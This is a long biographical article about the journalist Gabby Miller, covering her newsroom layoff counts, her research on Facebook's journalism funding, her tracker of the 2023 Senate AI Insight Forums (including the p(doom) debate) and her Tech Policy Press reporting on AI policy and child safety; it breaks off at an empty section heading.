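# Gabby Miller: career and reporting on US technology and AI policy

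## Education and posts before and after Tech Policy Press

Gabby Miller is an American journalist who has covered technology policy for Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit publication on technology, policy and democracy, and for the political news organization Politico. Her work on artificial intelligence includes a running tracker of the closed AI forums that four US senators hosted in late 2023. Between 2020 and 2023 she worked at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, where she counted newsroom layoffs and traced the money that technology companies gave to news publishers. Her employers' short biographies of her, written at different times, give different job titles and few dates, so much of the chronology comes from her bylines.

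### Education and Media Matters

Miller studied feminist and queer theory at Vassar College in New York State, according to Tech Policy Press' biography *Gabby Miller*, which was written after she left the publication. None of her biographies gives a graduation year.

Her first known job in the field was at Media Matters for America, a nonprofit watchdog that monitors conservative misinformation in the press. She was a Media Intelligence Coordinator there, according to an early Tow Center biography, and worked on data projects about trends in news coverage and about conservative media, including Reddit forums, talk radio, Fox News and Donald Trump's Twitter account. Her start and end dates are unknown, but her Media Matters author page lists four pieces from May 25, 2018 to March 27, 2019. Most of them measured airtime or guests. One found that Fox News spent just 20 minutes on the Justice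 Department's support for overturning the whole Affordable Care Act on the day after the announcement. Another found that guest panels on the Sunday political shows had leaned heavily conservative over three months.

She also earned a master's degree at Columbia's Graduate School of Journalism, where she concentrated on American politics and national security, according to the same Tow Center biography. Her thesis covered the Guantanamo Bay trials over the September 11, 2001, attacks and the public reckoning she expected over US-coordinated torture. The date of this degree is also unknown. She may have earned it in the year and a half between her last listed Media Matters byline and her first dated appearance at the Tow Center, or earlier.

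### Counting the newsroom cutbacks

By September 9, 2020, Miller was at the Tow Center, a research center within Columbia's journalism school that studies how technology changes journalism. On that date, the Columbia Journalism Review's *Introducing the COVID-19 Cutback Tracker* (2020) quoted her as a research fellow with the Journalism Crisis Project. The center ran the project with the Review, a magazine about the press that publishes much of the center's work. According to the Review's *The journalism crisis is gaining momentum*, the center planned to build a database of newsroom cutbacks while the magazine sent out a weekly newsletter on the crisis.

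Poynter (2020), a journalism institute that kept its own lists of layoffs and closures, credited the database to Miller and Pete Brown, a senior colleague at the Tow Center. Since March 2020, the center's researchers had been collecting reports from news stories, Twitter announcements, press releases and an online form. When a large chain announced cuts, they added every outlet it owned and labeled them "potentially affected", so the map includes some newsrooms that may not have lost any staff.

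Miller's follow-up dealt with this by counting only people who had permanently lost their jobs. In Columbia Journalism Review's *More than 6,150 news workers were laid off amid the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021), she reported at least 6,154 layoffs at 343 individual outlets and 35 chains from March 2020 through August 2021. At least 100 outlets closed, 14 of which later reopened in some form. Mergers and acquisitions eliminated another 42, for a net loss of 128.

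To reach the total, the center added official layoff notices to its earlier sources and emailed or called news organizations more than 200 times. It counted part-timers, reasoning that any lost income matters, and people in sales and other non-editorial jobs, because many newsrooms cannot survive without them. The center could not give a separate figure for journalists because most announcements did not specify which kinds of workers had lost their jobs. It excluded voluntary buyouts, retirements, and workers at off-site printing plants, and counted furloughs only if it could confirm that they had become permanent. For the 20 entries where nobody would give a number, it counted one job each.

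Most of these choices lower the total, which Miller called a likely underestimate. For example, the entry for MEL Magazine counts nine people, although roughly two dozen staff originally lost their jobs, according to the same entry. The list also overcounts somewhat by including about 90 positions that Bloomberg News cut worldwide, though it otherwise covers only the US industry.

Other tallies were in circulation, and a good part of the article explains why they differ. The New York Times had a figure of 37,000, which people often cited as layoffs, but it also took in furloughs and pay cuts. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas had attributed more than 3,100 layoffs at the Cosmopolitan Hotel in Las Vegas to Cosmopolitan magazine. That one mistake was about half the size of the Tow Center's whole total. (The firm corrected it after hearing of the error.)

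Miller wrote in the article that many of the later layoffs may not have been a direct result of the coronavirus, and that federal loans delayed some cuts without preventing them. A reporter at the Henry Daily Herald in Georgia lost a job early in the pandemic, got it back in May 2020 with loan money, and lost it again in July when the money ran out. Nonprofit newsrooms did much better, with only one in the database laying anybody off.

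Miller wrote about newsroom cuts again in October 2022, in Columbia Journalism Review's *Can unions save newsrooms from their cost-cutting corporate owners?* Gannett, the largest US newspaper chain, had just suspended matching contributions to retirement accounts and ordered five days of unpaid leave, but only for non-union staff. Miller interviewed Gannett journalists and academics, and reported on a NewsGuild of New York pay study covering six bargaining units at the company. It found median pay of $43,426 for journalists of color and $54,928 for white journalists. The difference in how Gannett treated union and non-union staff is decent evidence that a union can protect its members from a particular round of cuts. For the larger claim that unions safeguard the industry, the article relies on the opinions of people who mostly favored unions already, and Miller noted that few local newsrooms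 had one.

### Platforms and publishers

The layoffs report also discussed another source of relief, emergency grants from Facebook and Google, and warned that the grants deepened the news industry's dependence on the two companies. Relations between technology companies and the press became Miller's main subject. The Tow Center had been studying them since 2016 in a project described in Tow Center's *Platforms and Publishers*. An undated biography at the Columbia Journalism Review calls Miller a "senior researcher and reporter" who leads the project. Columbia Journalism Review's *A Tow Center Year in Review* (2022), the center's year-end summary dated December 20, gives her title as "senior reporting fellow", which Tech Policy Press later used too. Agor's *Gabby Miller*, a speaker biography, calls her a senior fellow and confirms that she led the project. The date she took over is unknown.

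Her first long piece on the subject, *A Hudson Valley newspaper turns to Substack, Meta to expand digitally*, appeared in the Columbia Journalism Review on February 22, 2022. It was a case study of Examiner Media, which printed four free weeklies north of New York City and had laid off staff when advertising dried up. Substack, a newsletter company, awarded Examiner's publisher, Adam Stone, $75,000 over a year to start a newsletter. Stone said Substack would keep 85 percent of the newsletter's revenue in the first year and 10 percent after that, which made the award closer to a cash advance than a grant. He then won a place in a training program run by Meta, Facebook's parent company, and credited its advice with turning short bursts of sign-ups into steady growth. After six months the newsletter had about 3,200 subscribers, of whom 300 paid.

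Miller interviewed Stone, the newsletter's editor and an outside specialist in local news. Substack's cofounder declined an interview and sent a short email. The support for the programs therefore comes largely from a grateful recipient, who could not disclose how much Meta had given. But Miller also related the recipient's account to a known pattern in philanthropy, in which funders keep choosing newsrooms that other funders have already approved.

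Later that year, Miller covered Canada's Online News Act, also known as Bill C-18, which would push Google and Meta to pay publishers for news, with binding arbitration if the two sides could not agree. For Columbia Journalism Review's *Everything to know about Canada’s Online News Act hearings* (2022), the Tow Center reviewed 32 opening statements from witnesses at seven parliamentary hearings. Miller sorted the arguments by theme and presented those of opposing witnesses side by side.

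Associations of established newspapers wanted the bill passed, but small digital publishers feared that secret deals would favor large companies and asked for a public formula that applied to everyone. Some also objected to a rule requiring newsrooms to employ at least two journalists to qualify. Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer expected the bill to bring publishers C$329 million a year, but thought about 75 percent might go to broadcasters.

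The deeper dispute was whether the platforms owed the publishers or the publishers owed the platforms. Kevin Chan of Meta told the committee that Facebook had sent Canadian publishers more than 1.9 billion clicks in a year, which the company estimated were worth over $230 million. The economist Hal Singer answered that previews of articles on the platforms make people less likely to click through. Sue Gardner, a professor of practice at McGill University, rejected the idea that the companies had been unfair but still wanted to take money from them through an independent fund. Miller did not take a side. Her article draws on opening statements, which witnesses prepare before any questioning, so it is better at showing their positions than at testing them. The article also discloses that one witness, Taylor Owen, was a former research director of the Tow Center.

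The largest piece of this work, *Where did Facebook’s funding for journalism really go?*, came out in Columbia Journalism Review on February 27, 2023. Facebook had promised in 2019 to spend $300 million over three years on news programs, partnerships and content around the world. It emphasized local news but kept no public record of payments. In the article, Miller reported on a database of every known grant program that the company had announced for US local newsrooms since 2018. The 17 programs in it had given $29,871,913 to 559 news organizations by the end of 2022.

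| Type of program | Total paid | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 grants (2020) | $16,492,813 | 457 |
| Accelerators, which combined training with grants (2018–2022) | $11,621,500 | 152 |
| Community Network grants (2019–2020) | $1,757,600 | 76 |

Some newsrooms appear in more than one row. More than half of the money was pandemic relief, which nobody could have planned for in 2019. It was spread unevenly, with 239 outlets getting $5,000 each and the Boston Globe and Newsday getting $390,000 each. Payments to newsrooms in the accelerators fell from nearly $3.7 million in 2021 to around $1.8 million in 2022, and that November Meta laid off several of the people who ran its journalism programs. Newsrooms that had gone through the training mostly praised it. Others told the Tow Center that they had applied repeatedly and got a rejection or no answer.

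The article lists large gaps in its tally, which excludes licensing deals and one-off gifts, such as $2.5 million to the Texas Tribune. The licensing deals were much bigger than the grants. Miller cited an Axios estimate that about fifty publishers had received some $105 million for Facebook's News Tab. Meta did not respond to a request for comment. The first version had slightly different totals, which MediaPost's *Meta Granted $29.4 Million To News Organizations* repeated along with a count of 564 recipients. On March 10, 2023, the center added newly discovered grants, removed four organizations that had received nothing and merged a duplicate entry. The revised text still gives the number of outlets that received at least $200,000 as 37 in one place and 34 in another.

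In an exchange recorded on openparliament.ca, a member of Canada's Parliament cited the earlier $29.4 million figure and asked Facebook why it had allocated only 10 percent of its commitment. The database cannot support that comparison, because the $300 million was a worldwide sum that included partnerships and content, while the database covers one kind of payment in one country over a somewhat different period. It does show how little of the spending on local newsrooms an outsider could trace.

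### Tech Policy Press and Politico

Miller joined Tech Policy Press as a staff writer in 2023. The month is unknown, but she published the first version of the tracker there on September 21. The Agor biography, from this period, lists her subjects as AI policy, platform regulation and litigation, and the European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on the duties of online platforms. She also kept up her earlier subject. In 2024 the International Journalism Festival's *Gabby Miller* page listed her, with Tech Policy Press as her affiliation, for a session on the end of Facebook's and Google's dominance in funding news.

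Tech Policy Press gives her years there as 2023 to 2024. She was still a staff writer on October 1, 2024, the date of *September 2024 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2024), a monthly summary of policy news that she co-wrote. The exact date she left is unknown.

She then moved to Politico, though the date she joined is unknown. A copy of her Bluesky profile stored in December 2025 reads "Reporter for Politico's Morning Tech". Morning Tech is a technology policy newsletter sent to subscribers every weekday morning, according to the UNC Center on Technology Policy. In October 2025, Politico assigned Katherine Long to anchor the newsletter (Roush, 2025, *Politico taps Long for tech team and Morning Tech newsletter*). The announcement does not mention Miller and is not evidence that her job changed.

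## How Miller documented the Senate's closed AI forums

The AI Insight Forums were nine closed meetings on AI that Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer hosted with Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young between September and December 2023. Schumer thought committee hearings were a poor fit for such a complex subject, and he wanted experts to talk to one another around a table while senators and their staff listened. The first forum, on September 13, brought in 22 people, including Elon Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and OpenAI's Sam Altman. Reporters and the public could not attend and would get only a readout afterward, according to VentureBeat's *Senate meeting with top AI leaders will be closed door*.

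Senators of both parties objected to the closed forums. Michigan Public (2023) reported that Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who attended, asked why the press was not allowed in. Josh Hawley, a Republican, refused to attend and compared the event to "a giant cocktail party", according to The Washington Times (2023). The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which assesses countries' AI policies, had written to Schumer in June to complain about earlier closed briefings and argue that Congress should do its work in the open. VentureBeat's *Senate begins private AI meetings* quotes the letter.

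The closed format also had defenders. Senator Dick Durbin told Communications Daily (2023) that he generally preferred public meetings, but that the closed one was more informal and "not a bad step, at this moment". Young later said the forums had produced a lot of candid conversation with no cameras present, in an interview that the investor Martin Casado published as *Why America Must Lead in AI Investment with Senator Todd Young* (2024). Lazzaro reported in a Fortune newsletter, *2023’s most pleasant surprise* (2023), that Mike Capps, who runs the AI company Howso and attended the seventh forum, thought no senator was performing for television. The candor was probably a real benefit, but the closed format left outsiders unable to tell which guests had swayed the people who would write the laws.

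### What went into the tracker

In *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, Miller (2023) set out to record who attended the forums, what they discussed and what came of the meetings, so that readers could see who was influencing lawmakers. She published the first version eight days after the first forum and the last update two days after the final one. Most entries list the attendees with their employers, the senators who dropped in and the issues discussed, and many link to documents and press coverage. She also asked participants to share materials or details.

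Her sources changed as the series went on. For the first forum she had official statements, remarks to the press, leaks and other outlets' stories, and she wrote that little was publicly known about the meeting. From the second forum on, she relied mostly on what participants told her afterward, except for the third. That entry draws on social media posts and statements from unions and a technology trade group, so it covers their positions on AI at work but little of what anybody said in the room.

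She also used participants' written statements. The organizers asked for up to five pages before each event, according to *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (Bourgon, 2023). Schumer's office posted the statements online, for example in *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* (U.S. Senate), but the official pages are not a full attendance record. *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* (U.S. Senate) names 15 participants where Miller listed 17, possibly because the other two submitted nothing.

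The tracker's figures for the nine forums add up to 165 places.

| Forum | Date in 2023 | Subject | Attendees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | September 13 | Opening discussion | 22 |
| 2 | October 24 | Innovation | 21 |
| 3 | November 1 | Workforce | 15 |
| 4 | November 1 | High-impact AI, such as in finance and health | 16 |
| 5 | November 8 | Democracy and elections | 18 |
| 6 | November 8 | Privacy and liability | 16 |
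| 7 | November 29 | Transparency and copyright | 19 |
| 8 | December 6 | Risk and doomsday scenarios | 17 |
| 9 | December 6 | National security | 21 |

The forums' 165 places went to 163 people, because two attended twice. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt went to the first and ninth forums, and Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO Technology Institute, a labor group, went to the second and eighth. Lazzaro wrote that the Senate had hosted 165 guests, a total that includes both of them twice. The Senate AI Working Group, which hosted the forums, put the number at "more than 150 experts" in its policy report *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (May 2024).

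Fewer senators came as the series went on. More than 65 attended the first forum, where they could not ask questions. Miller listed 11 senators besides the hosts at the two forums on November 8, five on November 29, two at the eighth forum and five at the ninth. Staff members attended more consistently, and Capps saw about 80 of them taking notes at the seventh forum.

### Who had a seat

After six forums, Miller counted 44 of the 108 attendees (about 41 percent) as coming from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from academia. Her civil society category included think tanks as politically different as the Center for American Progress and the Heritage Foundation, as well as labor unions, which by her figures had sent ten people.

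The mix of guests varied a lot between forums. Around 60 percent of those at the first were public figures from well-known technology companies, while a third of those at the workforce forum came from unions. Julia Stoyanovich, a New York University professor who attended the fourth, told Miller that she was unhappy with the first forum's balance but glad that later ones had more diverse voices.

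Miller called the ninth forum, on national security, "perhaps the least balanced" of all the forums. Its 21 attendees included people from just two civil society groups, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Brennan Center for Justice, and one union, the International Federation of Professional and Technical Engineers.

Other ways of counting make the judgment less clear. Going by the affiliations she listed, 11 of the 21 worked for companies, investors or an industry association, a smaller share than at the first forum. She also left think tanks such as the Center for Strategic and International Studies out of civil society here, although she had included them a month earlier. But of the seven guests who belonged to neither side of her comparison, two were retired officers, one was a former senator and one had directed the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. Few people in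 the room had an obvious reason to argue against military AI, so the judgment, qualified by "perhaps", seems fair. The official description in the U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Ninth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* is also clearly tilted towards military AI, since it included "maximizing AI development to bolster America’s military capabilities" in the forum's subject.

Miller noted that Schumer mentioned China, its government or its investors eight times in opening remarks of about 450 words, then asked Schmidt the first few questions. Technology companies asked the government to "make big bets on AI". Matthew Biggs, the engineers' union president, told Miller he had replied that such bets involved billions of taxpayer dollars and needed strict oversight. Patrick Toomey of the ACLU said that enforceable safeguards for civil rights had barely taken shape.

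Miller wrote in the tracker that the participants spent little time on whether to increase spending on military AI or on the dangers of doing so. The tracker also includes a different account from Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official who attended. Flournoy told Miller that responsible use was the backdrop to the whole discussion, and that the question was how to expand quickly within those limits.

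### The eighth forum and p(doom)

That morning's forum was about "doomsday scenarios". Schumer began by asking the 17 participants to give, in thirty seconds or less, their p(doom) and "p(hope)" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in all areas. P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that advanced AI leads to catastrophe, and p(hope) is presumably the equivalent for a good outcome.

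The question does not appear in Schumer's prepared remarks, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), which promised a discussion in "concrete and sober terms". Still, there is good evidence that it came up. Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023) had the story the same day from unnamed people in the room, who said that the answers were all over the place and that some participants declined to give one. Schumer confirmed the topic to Axios but would not offer a number of his own. In March 2024, Casado, who had been a participant, put the same question to Young, who answered "low, but not non-existent". (Casado remembered Young as the one who had asked it, while Miller and Axios both named Schumer.)

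Miller got participants to explain their answers on the record. Malo Bourgon is chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. He gave a p(doom) in the double digits but saw little use in making it more precise. He told her that the odds of a coin flip (50 percent), two heads in a row (25 percent) or Russian roulette (about 17 percent) would all be unacceptable.

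Bourgon's written statement was bleaker. He argued that human extinction is the most likely result if developers build smarter-than-human AI before they solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to want what people want. The two positions are compatible because this warning applies only if nobody solves alignment or stops the developers first.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, rejected the question. He told Miller that doom is "not a probability, it’s a decision problem", since people are choosing what will happen rather than forecasting the weather. Russell (2023) applied this view to policy in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, arguing that developers should have to show regulators that their systems are safe before releasing them, as already happens with nuclear power, aviation and medicines.

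Hodan Omaar, an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, did not give a number either. She put the risk in the same range as other unproven hypothetical risks, such as physicists creating a black hole with a particle accelerator. In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, Omaar (2023) wrote that people had wrongly feared the Large Hadron Collider, a giant accelerator in Europe, would destroy the Earth, and that halting the research would have been misguided. She still thought policymakers had to deal with the possible risks of AGI, because they could not know which experts were right. She proposed an institute, modeled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, that would devise tests for AGI and plan what to do if somebody built it.

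Okezue Bell, president of the civil society group Fidutam, told Miller that the participants argued less over whether AGI was achievable than over whether it should be the main doomsday scenario. Bell worried that present harms such as discrimination and disinformation could "snowball" into existential ones. In *AI Insight Forum Statement*, Bell called the choice between near-term and long-term risks a false one. Miller did not report a p(doom) from Bell.

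Russell made the most serious accusation. He told Miller that a number of people had put their p(doom) at zero, and that they coincided "almost perfectly" with the people who had a financial interest, including those who work for AI companies or invest in them. He was also a little surprised that the senators had invited them. Miller presented this as Russell's view, but she did not say who or how many had answered zero, and she quoted nobody from an AI company or investment firm in reply.

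Some of the written statements fit the charge. Casado (2023), in *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, warned of "AI doomerism" on behalf of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Andrew Ng, who runs the investment firm AI Fund, saw no plausible path from AI to human extinction. Ng (2023), in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, went through a sample calculation for the next 100 years:

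- A top AI system goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity: less than 1 in 1,000.
- Other leading AI systems fail to notice and stop it: less than 1 in 100.
- It gains the ability to kill everyone: less than 1 in 100.

Multiplying these gives 1 in 10 million. Ng offered the figure to illustrate the method, and it is only as reliable as the three guesses behind it. Someone giving a thirty-second answer could easily describe a number that small as zero.

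Other statements do not fit Russell's correlation between having money in AI and dismissing the danger. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, had an obvious financial stake, but he warned in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (Kaplan, 2023) that it may be tricky to keep systems safe once they approach their designers' intelligence. Mądry (2023), in *Statement of Aleksander Mądry*, wrote as OpenAI's head of preparedness that people should take catastrophic risk "extremely seriously". Ng argued that warnings can also serve the interests of those who make them, because big companies can use fear to get regulations that keep out competitors, and nonprofits can use it to raise funds. Neither Miller nor Schumer's office published a list of the answers, so Russell's correlation is still one attendee's account.

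Attendees told Miller that participants quickly dismissed the theory that warnings about AI were really a bid for regulatory capture, in which companies such as OpenAI would use regulation to keep competitors out. This claim in the entry looks doubtful, because Casado and Ng were both there and had just made that argument in writing. They may have fared badly in the discussion, or the people who spoke to Miller may have mistaken their own side's view for everyone's.

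Even so, her entry is much more informative than the official summary. In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023), Schumer listed points on which "we can all agree", including that alignment research is key to decreasing existential risk. The statement doesn't mention that some participants thought there was no such risk. The Washington Examiner's *'Doomsday' artificial intelligence* supports Miller's account, reporting that attendees described a clear divide over the extent of the danger.

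### Watermarks and facial recognition

Before the seventh forum, Young said publicly that there had not been "very significant disagreements" about the role of government. Participants described plenty of disagreement to Miller. Capps told Lazzaro that the contention was among the panelists, not the senators, which could reconcile the two accounts.

At the fifth forum, on elections, the panelists disagreed about watermarking, which means marking content as AI-generated. Senator Amy Klobuchar had introduced a bill to require disclaimers on political ads with AI-generated images or video. Yaël Eisenstat of the Anti-Defamation League doubted that labels were enough. With an Adobe executive in the room, she brought up a report by the Australian outlet Crikey that Adobe had been selling AI-generated images of the Israel-Gaza conflict. Adobe had labeled the images when licensing them, but Eisenstat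 told Miller that labeling does not stop all the harm once the images spread online. Amy Cohen, who represented state election directors, wanted a mark that people could read without technical knowledge. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worried instead that a mandate might cover something as harmless as automatic captions on a campaign video.

Miller called Hoan Ton-That, chief executive of the facial recognition company Clearview AI, an "eyebrow-raising" choice of guest for the fourth forum. Ton-That reportedly talked about helping Ukraine identify Russian soldiers and about tracking down child predators. A labor leader, whom Miller did not name, responded that facial recognition had also been used to surveil workers and identify protesters.

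Several people told Miller that Ton-That spoke for a notable amount of time, partly because participants could speak more freely than at a hearing. Sixteen people shared the two-hour forum. Dominique Harrison, a racial equity consultant, said there was no time to raise her hand again about unfair algorithms in banking. Candor was the main argument for the closed format, but here it seems to have left other guests with less time to speak.

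### Whose accounts, and who used them

The tracker depends on people who agreed to give Miller interviews or comments, mostly academics, advocates and union leaders. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, appears to be the only one who worked for an AI company. Other companies' views come mainly from written statements, public announcements and what other guests remembered. It is unclear whether their executives turned Miller down or she did not ask them.

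Miller sometimes includes her own opinions in the reporting. She wrote that critics often see voluntary commitments by technology companies as a way to avoid regulation, but did not name any critics. In the entry on the second forum, she found tension over regulation unsurprising because one guest, the investor Marc Andreessen, had just published a manifesto that "appeared to equate AI regulation with murder". Such remarks are easy to tell apart from the attendance lists and attributed quotations that make up most of the article.

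Other people soon used the tracker as a reference. Lazzaro referred Fortune's readers to Tech Policy Press for details of each session, though the same newsletter wrongly described the first forum's guests as only powerful technology executives. Miller's entry also mentions civil society leaders, including Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ tracker*, a page from NYU's engineering school, where Stoyanovich teaches, pointed readers to it. *{Resource} AI Insight Forum Testimonies*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommended it for collecting the statements in one place. None of these sources indicates whether senators or their staff read the tracker.

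The 2023 forums were private and, by Young's account, had no cameras. Yet in September 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders was planning a private briefing for senators on the dangers of AI, The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* contrasted it with the 2023 sessions and the "pressure to perform for cameras" there.

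## Coverage of AI policy, child safety and platforms at Tech Policy Press

Miller's other articles for Tech Policy Press dealt with AI policy, children's safety online and the regulation of large platforms. Many are reference pieces in which she and her co-authors condensed long government documents, listed what politicians had said or sponsored, or profiled companies before their executives testified. The pieces usually include dates, quotations or bill numbers, so readers can check them against the originals. Her interviews are harder to check because they depend on whom she chose to ask.

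### The Senate AI roadmap

The four senators who hosted the forums released their policy report, the Senate AI roadmap, on May 15, 2024. Miller summarized the 31-page report the same day in *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (2024), written with Ben Lennett, Tech Policy Press' managing editor, and Justin Hendrix, its editor and chief executive.

They sorted the recommendations into funding, new legislation and further study, and quoted most of them word for word, which lets a reader see how firm each one is. The funding requests are fairly definite and include chip research, a national AI research resource open to all 50 states, and AI testing at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In much of the legislation section, the senators only asked committees to "consider" measures such as a ban on social scoring or new transparency rules. One exception is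 a comprehensive data privacy law, which they said they supported.

AI risk comes up under all three headings. The senators wanted money for NIST's US AI Safety Institute and legislation to advance research on the risks of AI systems' capabilities. They suggested studying a center where AI companies and the government could share information about risks. They also wanted a framework for deciding when to put export controls on powerful AI, and another for deciding when a system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it.

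The senators also listed AGI, the subject of Schumer's p(doom) question at the eighth forum, for further study among the national security items. They noted that people disagree about what AGI is. They asked committees to define it, estimate how likely it is and how large the risks would be, and develop a policy based on that work, but proposed no rules for AGI itself.

The sorting is a bit loose. For example, a request to "develop legislation" on the data that financial companies use in AI models appears under further study. The article also omits the roadmap's proposal to spend at least $32 billion a year on non-defense AI research, which Lau and Tolentino (2024), in *May 2024 US Tech Policy Roundup*, called central to the plan. It doesn't include reactions to the roadmap, which Tech Policy Press published separately. According to Lau and Tolentino, technology trade groups praised the roadmap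 and civil society groups mostly criticized it. Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, called it "too flimsy to protect our values".

Schumer had said that committees would turn the roadmap into separate bills instead of one big one. The Senate Commerce Committee approved eight AI bills around the end of July, according to JD Supra (2024). Lau and colleagues reported that the House science committee approved nine on September 11, including the House version of the CREATE AI Act, which would establish the research resource. Committee approval only sends a bill to the full chamber.

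### NIST's draft guidance

Two weeks before the roadmap came out, Miller (2024), in *NIST Unveils Draft Guidance Reports Following Biden's AI Executive Order*, summarized four NIST drafts with a combined length of more than 200 pages. President Joe Biden's October 2023 order on AI had given the agency a six-month deadline. The drafts covered:

- **Synthetic content:** methods for labeling AI-generated material and tracing its origin, such as watermarks and metadata, and for preventing AI-generated child sexual abuse material.
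- **International standards:** a plan that separates topics ready for a standard from those that need more scientific work first.
- **Generative AI:** ten categories of risk, including information about weapons and "confabulation" (false output), with actions for managing them.
- **Secure software:** recommended practices for developing AI models, with each task ranked by priority.

Miller also described the feedback NIST wanted on each draft and gave the June 2 deadline, which matches the agency's own notice, NIST (2024). Readers could use the article to decide whether to comment. However, her statement that the generative AI draft sets out what organizations "must" do is misleading, because the framework it belongs to is voluntary, as she had explained just before.

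The only outside expert in the article is Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Toner thought the drafts were a step in the right direction and said they were not trying to solve the whole problem. She particularly liked the standards plan, because people had called for AI standards for years without saying what they wanted to standardize. She also said that NIST was badly short of money and staff, and that its buildings were reportedly crumbling. (The Senate roadmap asked for money to fix them.)

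NIST issued three final documents and one draft on July 26, 2024, according to Greenberg Traurig's *NIST Issues AI Risk-Management Guidance*. Hogan Lovells' *NIST and NTIA publish key resources on AI risk management and safety* explains that the draft was new and covered preventing the misuse of powerful models. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

### Kamala Harris's Senate record

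After Biden left the 2024 presidential race, the Democratic platform still mostly described his policies. In *Kamala Harris’ Views On Tech Policy, As Told By Her Senate Record*, Miller (2024) looked for evidence of Harris's own priorities in the technology bills she had introduced or cosponsored as a senator from 2017 to 2021.

The list has 53 bills and resolutions, each with its number, date, sponsor, status and a short description. Ten concern elections and only two concern AI, both bills by Senator Brian Schatz to help federal agencies use it. Harris introduced eight of the 53 herself, including two that would make it a crime to share intimate images without consent and one on quantum computing research. Those eight are better evidence of her priorities than the rest, since senators can easily add their names to a colleague's bill. Miller made a similar distinction, saying that the list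 showed what Harris had supported and, in some cases, what she might prioritize.

The article ends with the 21 search terms used on Congress's website, so anybody could repeat the search. Broad terms such as "data", "online" and "consumer" returned bills with little connection to technology policy, such as one on the treatment of prisoners.

The status lines are less reliable. The entry for one cybersecurity bill dates its Senate passage five months before its introduction. The status lines also track individual bill numbers, so they can miss a proposal that becomes law through another bill. Miller listed the Stop Enabling Sex Traffickers Act as never having come up for a vote, but its main provisions became law in 2018 as part of a House bill. Harris lost the election two months after the article appeared, so her Senate record was never tested as a predictor of her policies as president.

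### Generative ghosts

In *Will Generative Ghosts Help or Haunt?*, Miller (2024) reported on a paper by Meredith Ringel Morris of Google DeepMind and Jed Brubaker of the University of Colorado Boulder. They used "generative ghosts" to mean AI systems that represent dead people and can remember, plan and produce new content in character. Earlier "griefbots" mostly reused text the dead person had left behind. A generative ghost might also carry out tasks or take part in the economy with little supervision.

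Miller began with the South Korean startup DeepBrain AI, which charged €10,000 to €20,000 to film and interview someone for seven hours and build a digital double. For about €1,000 more, relatives could have a 30-minute "reunion" with the double after the person's death.

Most of the article is about design choices. A ghost that sends notifications could encourage an addictive attachment in a grieving person, so it might be safer to let only the living start a conversation. A kill switch could stop a ghost that had been hacked or programmed to harass people. But the family could feel that they had lost the person a second time if the ghost was shut down, the company failed or the technology became obsolete.

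Miller wrote that the harms were still largely theoretical and concluded that whether ghosts became a comfort or a threat would depend largely on their design, which is close to Morris and Brubaker's own approach. She disclosed that Google had funded the paper and noted that Google was among the companies yet to address such questions, but she quoted no independent expert who might have given more weight to law or the business model.

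Morris and Brubaker produced a later version of the paper, *Generative Ghosts* (2025). That November, the University of Colorado Boulder (2025) reported that Brubaker still had no answers to some of the same questions, including how people could stop others from making ghosts of them.

### Child safety in the courts

In December 2023, Miller thought Congress was unlikely to pass a child safety law soon. In *2024 Set To Be Crucial Year For Child Online Safety Litigation*, Miller (2023) focused instead on the courts, explaining who was suing the social media companies and why.

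| Who sued | Main argument | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| State attorneys general, against Meta | Meta knowingly addicted children and, in the main federal suit, illegally collected data from those under 13 | 42 attorneys general, ten suits |
| Families, against Meta, Google, Snap and TikTok | The platforms' design is unreasonably dangerous | Thousands of families |
| School districts, against the same four companies | The platforms are a public nuisance that strains schools' mental health services | More than 600 districts |

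The private suits target product design because Section 230, a federal law, generally protects online services from liability for what their users post. Courts had partly accepted this approach. In October 2023, a California judge threw out claims that the products were defective but let negligence claims proceed. A federal judge let similar claims go ahead in November. Miller corrected her description of the federal order a month after publication, with a dated note at the end of the article.

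Miller interviewed two people who both favored stronger action against the companies. Angela Campbell, an emeritus law professor at Georgetown who had worked to pass the 1998 children's privacy law, thought the evidence that Meta knew about its underage users was very strong, but considered many of the suits and bills unlikely to succeed. Matthew Bergman, whose law firm represents families, was more optimistic and said, "we have crossed a Rubicon here". Bergman had an interest in the outcome, and the rulings only allowed the cases to continue. Miller didn't interview a lawyer for the companies, but she described their court victories over state laws, including a September 2023 order blocking California's design rules for services that children are likely to use. An appeals court upheld part of that order in August 2024 and sent the rest back to the lower court, according to JD Supra's *Youth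 Online Privacy in 2024 and Beyond*.

### The January 2024 hearing

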